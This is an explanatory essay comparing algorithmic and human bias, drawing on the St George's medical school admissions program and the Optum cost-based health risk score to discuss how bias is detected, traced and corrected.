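# Bias in machine learning and bias in human institutions: what is specific to algorithms and what can be corrected

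## The argument that biased algorithms and biased people are different problems

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people. It drew wide public attention in the second half of the 2010s, when journalists and researchers reported disparities by race and sex in software used for hiring, criminal justice and health care. People had long made the same kinds of decisions with biases of their own.

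Here, *bias* means a systematic difference in how a person, institution or system treats or judges groups, whatever its cause. *Discrimination* is bias that puts people at a disadvantage because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. *Machine learning* means building a decision rule by fitting it to past examples instead of writing it by hand. The fitted rule is a *model*, and the quantity it predicts is its *target*, which may differ from what its users care about. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for race or medical costs for illness.

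*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), a New York Times column by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, compared two studies he had co-written. In one, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or white names. The other examined a risk score that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. Black people fared worse in both. Mullainathan thought the similarity ended there, and that the algorithm's bias was much easier to correct than the employers' bias.

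His first reason is that bias is easier to detect in an algorithm. The résumé study was a *paired audit*, a test in which researchers send two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership and compare the replies. It measured the *callback gap*, the difference between two groups in the share of applications that get a positive reply. The study took months of faxing applications and waiting for voicemails, and because the gap was an average over many employers, it did not show that any one firm was at fault. With the health algorithm, researchers could check how it would handle a patient, repeat this hundreds of thousands of times, and map the racial differences.

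The second reason is that the causes of bias are easier to identify in an algorithm. In a talk earlier that year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) pointed out that hiring managers may not know what they are looking for, may be wrong about it, or may lie, whereas anyone who builds a predictive model has to write down its target. Algorithms are also easier to repair. Programmers can update software, but on Mullainathan's reading of the research, training people out of implicit bias (bias they do not avow and may not notice) has at best a modest effect. He and his colleagues already had a prototype that would fix the health score, and so did its manufacturer.

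Two studies are weak support for a general rule, and these two are not fully comparable. The researchers tested employers covertly from outside, but they tested the algorithm with access to its data and, later, with its maker's help. Mullainathan himself called that kind of access very rare.

"Fixing" also covers several jobs that can succeed or fail separately. Correcting a biased decision process takes five steps:

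1. finding the bias;
2. tracing its cause;
3. changing the decision rule;
4. confirming that the change holds in use;
5. undoing harm already done.

Mullainathan's argument is strong on the first three but offers little on the fourth. A prototype is not evidence there, because a model that does well on stored records may do worse once new cases arrive or staff start overriding it. The argument offers nothing on the fifth, since a software update does not compensate the people the old version turned away.

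### What an investigator could ask of an algorithm

Mullainathan had worked out a fuller version of the argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), written with two computer-science and policy researchers and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The paper starts from the difficulty of proving discrimination. US law recognises two main kinds. *Disparate treatment* is using a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, to decide about someone. *Disparate impact* arises from a rule that does not mention a protected characteristic but disadvantages a group without adequate justification. In either case a court has to work out why a gap exists, and the evidence is usually poor when people made the decisions. If a firm made ten hires in five years, based on twenty plausible qualifications, no two candidates are similar enough to compare. Statistics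 about a whole system may not help an individual either. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* the US Supreme Court rejected a Black defendant's statistical evidence on death sentences because it did not prove discrimination in his own case.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code, but they think this matters less than people suppose, because an investigator can run the model. They distinguish two programs that usually share one name. The *screener* takes an applicant's details and returns a score, and the *trainer* is the procedure that produces the screener from past data. For the trainer, people choose the outcome to predict, the available inputs, and the training data and method. After that, the screener follows more or less mechanically, so an investigator can look for bias in those choices. Someone who suspects sabotage in the training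 can repeat it on the same data and see whether it produces a markedly more accurate model.

They also give this some algebra. Write D for the average difference between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group on some quantity. Then the gap in the scores splits into four parts:

D(score) = D(true) + [D(measured) − D(true)] + [D(best) − D(measured)] + [D(score) − D(best)]

"True" is real productivity, "measured" is the outcome the designer chose to record, and "best" is the ideal prediction of that outcome from the inputs the designer kept. In an invented example, men and women at a data-entry firm enter equal amounts of data, so the true gap is 0. The firm instead records hours at work, and men average 4 points more, so the measured gap is 4. The application form leaves out something that would have favoured women, and the best prediction from the remaining inputs has a gap of 5. Training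 on too little data widens the gap in the final scores to 7. The choice of outcome contributed 4 points, the choice of inputs 1 and the training 2.

The equation is true by arithmetic, since the added terms cancel. It is useful only if someone can measure its parts, and the first part is difficult to measure. If the firm never recorded real output, no amount of data will show how much of the gap in hours reflects productivity and how much comes from using hours as the measure. Someone has to argue that output is what counts. With an algorithm, the choice of hours is on record, so people can dispute it.

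Kleinberg and colleagues argue that all of this depends on laws requiring firms to store the training data and every other component of a model, and to open them to examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Writing with the same co-authors, Sunstein (2020) again made the benefit depend on "the right changes to legal and regulatory systems". Mullainathan added the need for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the United States had no such regime. There are also commercial obstacles, since vendors guard their models as intellectual property and an agency that has bought one may be unable to pay for updates.

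Researchers who study bias in people cannot inspect how a decision was made, so they must infer bias from decisions and their results. One common method, the outcome test, compares how often decisions about different groups succeed. If police searches of one group turn up contraband less often, for instance, that suggests officers search its members on weaker grounds. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, ran the standard test on California police stops. It indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large agencies, a result strange enough to cast doubt on the test's findings elsewhere. Their improved test, which also compares how often police act, found consistent discrimination against racial minorities. Statisticians can therefore make progress with human decisions, though slowly. An outsider without access to a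 vendor's model is in much the same position, so the advantage Mullainathan describes belongs to whoever holds the model and its records.

The argument also applies mainly to one type of system. The framework of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that the model and its data stay fixed long enough for someone to inspect them, and they exclude web search and online advertising, where models retrain constantly. A *feed algorithm*, the system that chooses and orders the posts a social media user sees, can raise the same difficulty. Critics also often blame it for a different sort of harm, the *echo chamber*, a setting in which people meet mostly views like their own, which reinforces what they already believe. This can happen even if no single decision about any one person is wrong. Language models fit the framework awkwardly for another reason. They first learn from raw text and then go through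 *post-training*, further training to make them helpful and well behaved, so a recruiter who asks one to rank applicants is using a system that nobody trained to predict job performance.

### How bias gets into a decision

Zuiderveen Borgesius's (2018) study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, follows a list by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst in describing how bias enters a model. The most important sources are copied judgments, a poorly chosen target, unrepresentative examples, proxies, and feedback from earlier decisions. All five have human counterparts, some closer than others.

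A model that predicts what a person would have decided will repeat that person's biases. Mullainathan illustrates this with baseball, where an umpire is supposed to call a strike if the ball passes through a defined zone. A program that measured the ball's position would apply the rule, while a program trained on umpires' past calls would reproduce their mistakes. Similarly, a new recruiter who learns the job by studying whom the firm hired before is learning from the same data as a model trained on those hiring decisions.

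An algorithm can be biased because it is built to predict a poor target. No dataset directly records who is a "good employee", so somebody has to choose a measure. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that if a firm picks "rarely late", it may penalise people with an immigrant background, who are on average poorer and live further from work, even where they do the job better. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, give the example of a university that predicts "student success" as measured by first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in the first year, second-year grades would treat them better. Managers choose bad measures too, but they usually apply them less strictly and can notice that an employee who is always late is also the best salesperson, whereas a model has only the target. Machines differ from people more in this source of bias than in any other. The difference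 does not always favour people, since a vague human standard leaves room for prejudice as well as exceptions.

A model can be biased because its training examples are unrepresentative. A face recogniser trained on photographs of celebrities, for example, will probably do worse on groups with few celebrities in them. A subtler form of this is the selective labels problem: an employer knows how well people performed only if it hired them, and a college knows grades only for those it admitted. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview below average. The firm's records will then understate how well women do, and would mislead a person studying them in the same way as a model trained on them.

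If police pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime, they can start a feedback loop: they record more crime there, a model trained on the records predicts more, and police send more officers in response. Feedback loops also occur without algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Word, Zanna and Cooper in which white students interviewed Black and white applicants, and sat further from the Black applicants and gave them less time. In a second round, trained interviewers treated randomly chosen students the way either the Black or the white applicants had been treated. Observers rated the students who got the colder treatment as giving worse interviews, which suggests that interviewers' bias can create the evidence that appears to support it.

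### Proxies, in machines and in people

The contrast between people and machines is hardest to maintain when bias works through proxies. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that human and machine bias can have the same structure, and that neither has to contain an explicit prejudice.

Her machine example is a very simple machine learning program. It places past cases on a line by age, each labeled "good with computers" or "bad with computers". For a new person, it finds the five nearest cases and takes a majority vote. If most of the older people in the data are labeled "bad", a new older person is too. The stereotype comes from a neutral distance calculation and the pattern in the data, though no line of the code states it. That pattern may describe the world accurately, perhaps because of earlier discrimination.

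Johnson's human example involves colleagues who each step in, unasked, to help an elderly academic called Jan join a Zoom call. One says that old people are bad with computers. Another sincerely believes that old people are as good with computers as anyone and cannot explain why she helped; she may be comparing Jan with people she has met, much as the program does. A third has never considered Jan's age, but he has noticed that Jan trusts Fox News, whose median viewer is 65, and he thinks people who trust Fox News are bad with computers. All three treat Jan the same way, though the third would pass any test for prejudiced beliefs about old age.

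This weakens one contrast that Kleinberg and colleagues draw, that an algorithm, unlike a person, has no taste for discrimination and no hidden motive, because many biased people may have neither. It also undermines the simplest audit, since changing the race on a form reveals nothing about a model that works from postcodes and never receives race. The auditor has to find out which group people belong to and compare what happens to them, which takes more data and an argument about who counts as similar. Still, an auditor can test the program with as many altered questions as they like, which they can't do with Jan's third colleague. Johnson shows that the two biases can work alike, but they can still differ in how hard they are to investigate.

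Johnson is more pessimistic about correcting bias. If designers remove race from the inputs, the model falls back on whatever correlates with it. If they also remove the correlates, the model may lose accuracy, because in an unequal society useful information often also marks group membership. Her example is a philosophy department that hires on publication record. Women write roughly 14 to 16 percent of the papers in philosophy journals but make up about a quarter of the faculty. Keeping the criterion puts women at a disadvantage, but dropping it discards something that does indicate merit by the profession's usual standards. She concludes that there are "no purely algorithmic solutions", and human committees face the same dilemma.

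Giving the model the protected characteristic is a partial remedy, which Johnson mentions in a footnote and Kleinberg and colleagues tested. They simulated college admissions using records of 4,274 white and 469 Black American students from a cohort that entered eighth grade in 1988. They held the share of admitted students with low college grades constant at 14 percent. A model blind to race admitted a class that was 7 percent Black. Adjusting the data so that both groups had the same average school record raised this to 11 percent, and a model that used race reached 19 percent. The blind model misranked many Black applicants because it applied the same relationship between school and college results to both groups, when the relationship actually differed.

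The sample of Black students is small and old, and the result comes from a simulation, not real admissions decisions. Even so, it is decent evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment is sometimes caused by hiding the characteristic from the algorithm. An engineer could change the decision rule to use race in very little time, but an institution may not be legally free to do so. Using race to decide about someone is disparate treatment, and the researchers expected American courts to be very uncomfortable with it.

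### Compared with people, or compared with an ideal

Disputes about whether an algorithm is biased often mix up two comparisons, one with the people who would otherwise decide and one with a standard of fairness that perhaps nobody meets. These can lead to opposite verdicts on Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which news reports described as sexist. If the tool is judged against an ideal, Amazon was right to scrap it. Mullainathan replied that scrapping it left in place the hiring process from which the tool had learned its bias. He relied on press reports and had no figures for either the recruiters or the tool, so the tool could have been more biased than the recruiters, for instance by applying their preferences with fewer exceptions.

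Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a way to estimate "unjustified" disparities, meaning how much better one group fares than another when people in both have comparable qualifications. A disparity can count as unjustified even if the decider did not mean to discriminate and never looked at which group anyone belonged to. Because the measure does not depend on the decider's reasoning, an analyst can apply it to both a recruiter and a model.

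Neither comparison shows how easily someone could correct the system. A model may be worse than the people it replaced and still be easier to correct, or better than them but hard to change because nobody can afford to reopen the vendor's contract. Some critics reject such comparisons altogether because they think a model cannot be judged apart from the institution that uses it.

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation from some norm, so whether an algorithm is biased depends on the norm, and the same code can be biased at one university and unbiased at another. Two norms for risk scores can conflict. *Calibration* means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For example, if six in ten white defendants with a certain score go on to reoffend, so do six in ten Black defendants with that score. The *false positive rate*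 is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, and many people think it should be equal across groups. When groups differ in their *base rate*, or how common the outcome is in each, an imperfect predictor generally cannot satisfy both norms. Johnson notes that researchers take this kind of conflict to apply to human judges as much as to software.

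## St George's medical school: a program that copied its selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70 percent of those interviewed, so most rejections came at the first stage, based on a written form. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, who also assessed applications, wrote a computer program to take over that stage. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors so that all applicants would be treated the same.

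Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, wrote rules to match, and kept adjusting them. In 1979 both the program and the human assessors graded that year's applicants, and the two sets of grades matched at 90 to 95 percent. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Franglen wrote the rules by hand, so this was not quite machine learning, but he was fitting them to past decisions in order to reproduce the panel's choices. The 1979 trial therefore tested only whether the program graded like the panel, not whether the panel chose well.

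The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth as proxies to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three on average, whatever their academic record. Penalising applicants for their inferred race is disparate treatment, which British law calls direct discrimination. McManus (1998), in *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997*, gives St George's as his example of it.

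Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, argued from the 90 to 95 percent figure that the program had added no new bias and only reflected existing bias. That is likely, given how Franglen built the program, but the figure doesn't prove it. If the program and the panel agreed on 95 percent of 2,000 applicants, they disagreed on 100, more than the number the program was later thought to have wrongly rejected each year. Lowry and Macpherson call the figure a correlation, which would be even weaker evidence about individual cases. Testing whether the program was more biased than the panel would have required comparing their grades separately for each group.

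### One application, two scores

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's, had worked on discrimination for years and noticed handwritten numbers on the forms of the applicants he interviewed. He wrote to the dean four times to ask how the school selected students, and got one reply, which did not address his concerns. Collier writes in *A Racist Episode* that he found the answer by accident in November 1986, when he walked past an open office door and saw a junior administrator, William Evans, entering applications into the program.

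The screen had questions about sex and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to enter the application he was halfway through as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, which meant an interview. Collier then asked him to change the answers to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection because a high score counted against the applicant.

The 18-point gap is consistent with a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and three for being a woman. Collier changed both entries at once, so his test could not separate the two effects, though Evans told him that race weighed much more heavily. One application would normally be far too small a sample, but it was enough to prove that the program counted race or sex against applicants, because the rule was fixed and the rest of the form had stayed the same.

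Nobody could have run this test on the panel. Assessors who saw the same form twice might have remembered it, or guessed the purpose of the exercise and graded more carefully. If different assessors had graded the two versions, bias would have been hard to separate from ordinary disagreement between colleagues. A paired audit of the school was possible, but it would have required invented exam results and a referee for each applicant, and a single pair would have proved very little.

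Two British doctors, Aneez Esmail and Sam Everington, did try this on hospitals. In a study published in 1993, they sent pairs of equivalent CVs, one under an English name and one under an Asian name, to hospitals advertising 23 junior posts. *Beyond unconscious bias* (Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel, 2025) reports that eleven hospitals shortlisted neither candidate, six shortlisted both, six shortlisted only the one with the English name, and none shortlisted only the one with the Asian name. If names had made no difference, each of the six split decisions would have been equally likely to favour either candidate, and the chance of all six favouring the same side would have been 1 in 32. This is reasonable evidence of bias in hospitals generally but, as with Mullainathan's résumé study, not in any particular one.

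Police arrested the researchers, and The Independent's *Doctors' arrests halted race bias research* reported that this stopped a planned extension of the study to teaching hospitals. Esmail and Everington (2020), in *The perils of researching racial discrimination*, recall that they were charged with fraud but not prosecuted, and that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, threatened them with misconduct proceedings. Collier had needed only a colleague at a keyboard to test the St George's program.

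### People who already knew

The St George's case supports the claim that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect. But several people had seen the penalties before Collier did, and the school kept using the program.

Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review some years later, in which staff noticed that name and birthplace affected the score. Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports the school's claim that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point during reviews. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Collier was a party to the dispute and writing more than thirty years later, but he quotes a confidential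 internal memo about a warning that Evans gave in 1984. Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it".

Franglen's reassurance makes sense if the program was meant to match the panel. By that standard, the penalty for foreign names was not a fault, because it made the predictions more accurate. When Collier told him in 1986 that the program was illegal and had to stop at once, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse". He may have meant an earlier version of the program or the selectors themselves.

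The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. Colleagues shunned Collier and told him he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. He became one several years later, and after that received a public apology. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. It also criticised the staff, many of whom did not know what the program contained. Those who did know had not reported it.

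The commission could have served a formal notice on the school but decided not to. St George's cooperated with the inquiry and scrapped the program. Deleting only the penalties would have left in place a program built to imitate selectors whose judgment the school now had reason to doubt. Most of the commission's recommendations concerned people. It wanted everyone who used a selection program to find out what was in it, all selectors to be trained about discrimination, and no single person to control any stage of the process.

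The school did much less for the people it had already rejected. It tried to contact those who might have been harmed, and offered places to three previously unsuccessful applicants. The program had been in use for about four years, so if the commission's upper estimate held throughout, about 240 people had wrongly missed an interview. At the school's usual rate of offers, around 170 of them would have got a place. That figure is a maximum, and some of those people presumably trained elsewhere, but three offers is still very few.

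### Counting applicants by race

St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it made them wonder what the other schools were doing.

Collier and Burke got the figures from a survey that counted names among students taking their final exams between 1982 and 1984. A medical degree takes at least five years, so those students had got in before the program took over, and the figures are weak evidence of its effects. Younge gives another reason why the school could have a respectable intake despite biased screening. Of its non-Caucasian entrants, 37 percent came through clearing, the late process that fills empty places once exam results are out, compared with 11 percent of Caucasian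 entrants. Many had evidently missed out on an ordinary offer and got in later on their grades.

The make-up of a student body is weak evidence of discrimination unless you also know who applied. A school that attracts many minority applicants can reject them unfairly and still admit more of them than a school where few apply. McManus made this objection to Collier and Burke's survey, which had treated differences between schools as evidence of discrimination. Nobody could properly compare applicants with admitted students, because the national form did not record race. Researchers had to classify people by surname, much as Franglen's program did.

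The commission therefore recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them, but there is no good alternative. St George's had discriminated by race even though the form did not ask about it, and without that information nobody else could measure the result. The admissions council began collecting ethnicity data in autumn 1989, partly because of the inquiry.

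McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to start in 1991. After allowing for exam results, date of application and other differences, they found that the odds of acceptance (the number accepted divided by the number rejected) were 1.46 times as high for white applicants as for minority applicants. The ratio for the 1986 intake had been 2.7. If half of white applicants got in, a ratio of 2.7 means that about 27 percent of comparable minority applicants did, and a ratio of 1.46 means about 41 percent. The fall in the ratio is large, but the two studies differed somewhat in method, and neither shows how much of the improvement was due to the St George's case.

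Once McManus and colleagues knew whether an applicant had a European surname, knowing the person's ethnicity did not help them predict rejection. If selectors had been responding to a real difference in motivation or experience between ethnic groups, ethnicity should have predicted rejection at least as well as surname did. The researchers concluded that selectors were using surnames to identify ethnic minorities and discriminate against them. So in 1990 people at some medical schools were apparently still judging applicants by surname, as the St George's program had. The disadvantage to minority applicants was statistically significant at 12 of the 28 schools, and the estimate was in the same direction at 15 of the other 16.

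The study also found that teachers predicted final exam grades equally accurately for white and minority applicants, but among applicants with high predicted grades, those from minorities were less likely to receive an offer. McManus and colleagues proposed removing names from the forms and selecting students only after their results were known.

This is about as good as evidence on human selectors gets, short of an experiment, and it took thousands of long questionnaires and a good deal of statistical modelling. It could still miss a small penalty at one school, which can easily disappear in a national average. The same group's national studies of the 1981 and 1986 intakes found no discrimination against women, although St George's was deducting points from women during part of that period.

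Recording ethnicity did not end the arguments either. In *Acceptance into medical school and racial discrimination*, Esmail, Nelson and colleagues (1995) analysed the 1992 intake and found that white applicants' odds of acceptance were 1.15 times higher among those with top grades and 2.02 times higher among the rest. They could sort grades into only two bands, and warned that differences within a band might explain part of the gap. McManus later found little relation between the schools they had named as discriminating and those in his own data. He attributed this to their methods, particularly their use of final entry instead of offers, because entry also depends on which school students choose. This criticism is fair, though he was defending his own results.

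McManus's 1998 report covered nearly 93,000 applications to 27 schools. Women no longer fared worse than men, and men fared worse at nearly half the schools. The Independent reported that 18 of the 27 had "disadvantaged" ethnic minority applicants. McManus chose that word carefully because his data lacked predicted grades, references and interview results. He could show that minority applicants did worse than others with similar recorded qualifications, but not that selectors had rejected them because of race. He noted that the accusation of discrimination was "readily proven" at St George's because the selection process was written into a program.

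With better records, researchers can now study other kinds of disadvantage too. In *Access to medical schools for students from disadvantaged backgrounds*, Woolf, Medisauskaite and Boustani (2025) found that applicants from fee-paying schools in England were still more likely to get an offer than others with similar grades and backgrounds. But applicants from the poorest neighbourhoods did better than similar applicants with the same grades from richer neighbourhoods. Woolf and colleagues think this may be because many medical schools now deliberately take background into account. If so, human selectors can change their rule when they decide to.

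The records remain difficult to access. Esmail and Everington had to use parliamentary privilege to get figures on medical school intake in the 1990s. More recently, researchers at Imperial College London and Cambridge studied around 215,000 applications for specialist medical training from 2021 to 2024. Patel reports in *Study reveals persistent inequalities in NHS speciality training recruitment* that ethnic minority doctors trained in the UK had lower success rates, and that the team had to assemble the data through a series of Freedom of Information requests.

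## A US health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools, which as a class covered about 200 million people a year by industry estimates. Mullainathan, a co-author, later compared this study with his résumé experiment. The St George's program imitated its human selectors, whereas the health score's bias came from predicting cost instead of illness.

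The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white, all of them insured. For each patient they could see the data that went into the score, the score itself, and the diagnoses, test results and costs that followed.

The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors background information and asked whether the programme would help.

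Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same risk score by counting their active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

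To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so its result doesn't predict what a better score would achieve. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, the change was smaller.

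### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The score's inputs came from one year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was designed to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Suppose, for example, that care costs $2,000 a year per chronic condition for people in group A, and $1,500 for people in group B, who find it harder to see a doctor. A model predicts everyone's costs perfectly, and a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Someone in group A gets in with four conditions, but someone in group B needs six, because five conditions give a predicted cost of only $7,500.

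This score is perfectly calibrated for cost. Of the people with a score of $6,000, those in group A go on to cost $6,000 and so do those in group B. But the first have three conditions and the second have four. If s is the score and c is a group's cost per condition, then

number of conditions = s / c

so at any given score, people in group B have 2,000/1,500 times as many conditions, or a third more. As long as c differs between the groups, a score that is calibrated for cost can't also be calibrated for illness.

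The real score behaved similarly. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only how well the score predicted cost would have found little wrong. Yet care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Average costs were still higher for Black patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were considerably sicker, but the difference was smaller than their illnesses would suggest.

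Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call this mechanism harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias, which qualifies Mullainathan's claim that bias is easy to find in an algorithm. Running the model hundreds of thousands of times would not have exposed the problem without separate data on illness. In the equation from Kleinberg and colleagues, the bias is in the difference between the measured outcome and the true one. Obermeyer and colleagues could estimate that difference because hospitals record illness as well as cost, whereas the invented data-entry firm never recorded output.

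The target also affects whether a model should use race. In the simulated college admissions, using race helped Black applicants because the model was predicting roughly the right thing. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* reports a similar result for a health score that relied on family history, which was less completely recorded for Black participants. Without race, the score underestimated their risk, and adding race raised their share of the top half of scores from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. But if the target is cost, adding race might only help a model predict how little the health system will spend on Black patients. Obermeyer and his co-authors warn in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs.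 They had found this fault far more often than models that try to predict the right target but do so poorly for underserved groups.

### Trying other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained the models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table describes the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients under each model.

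| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The patients selected this way accounted for about a quarter less of total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which is the part that a programme meant partly to save money can hope to prevent. A health system that cared only about savings would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable cost, which would also have raised the Black share by half.

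The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing this analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and got the same result: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

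This result is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, since little besides the target had changed. It is weaker evidence about how well the new score would work, because the test used past records and measured bias in chronic conditions, which are probably close to what the health part of the new index predicted.

Other researchers have since found the same cause. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained care management models on a nationally representative survey. Their models had the same bias, and simple statistical corrections reduced it significantly. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examined the original case by comparing two models that differed only in what they were trained to predict. Training on illness instead of cost reduced the racial gap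 by about 0.47 conditions, in a group of patients who averaged 1.35 conditions.

Illness is also an imperfect target, because a condition usually gets into the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a diabetes score trained on doctors' diagnoses that underestimated the risk for every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If Black patients at the academic hospital also had more undiagnosed illness, the study understated the original bias, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still score them too low.

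Some organisations have only cost data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used data from the Obermeyer study to test what they could do. Leaving some inputs out of a model trained on cost made it fairer and better at finding patients with at least three chronic diseases. This can happen because an input that mainly reflects access to care can improve a forecast of spending while making it a worse guide to illness.

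### What happened to the repaired score

In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to put their improvements into a future version of the software. They had not named the manufacturer, but Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, confirmed that the software was its product. According to MarketBeat's *Racial bias in health care software aids whites over blacks* (2019), Optum called the findings "misleading", arguing that hospitals can and should supplement the cost model with their own social and economic data.

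New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, telling the company to show that its product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it. In the letter, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful in New York whether or not anyone intended them. UnitedHealth replied, according to Government Technology, that the researchers had found its model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but that does not justify using it to measure need.

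Obermeyer testified before the US Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 (transcript in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*). He described working unpaid with the company to rebuild the algorithm, but said it was "not totally clear what has happened" since. He did not know whether the company was still selling the original version. None of the companies with cost-based scores had publicly disavowed them. He estimated that about 150 million patients a year were affected at the time of the 2019 study. The committee's chair, Ron Wyden, suggested that 100 million were still affected, and a few minutes later attributed that judgment to Obermeyer, who had given no current figure.

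Obermeyer was more definite in his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), where he said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". On an undated product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, Optum offers the software as a way to find the people who would benefit most from such programmes. We can't tell from the page whether the biased version is still in use, because the page may be old, and Optum could have changed what the software predicts and kept the name.

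There is therefore good evidence that the repair worked on stored data, but no public evidence that it reached patients. Checking whether it did would take a study of what happens when a programme changes its selection rule. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* has a suitable design. It followed 9,266 patients on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, after about half of them moved from selection by predicted risk to selection by expected benefit.

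Neither the 2019 paper nor Obermeyer's testimony mentions any effort to find patients the old score had missed. A hospital with stored records could run the new score on them to identify those patients, then contact them. This would be much easier than tracing rejected applicants was for St George's.

### US rules on clinical algorithms

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not yet oversee these systems when the Senate held its hearing, as Wyden (2024) complained in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*. In May 2024, HHS issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. One section of the rule prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools".

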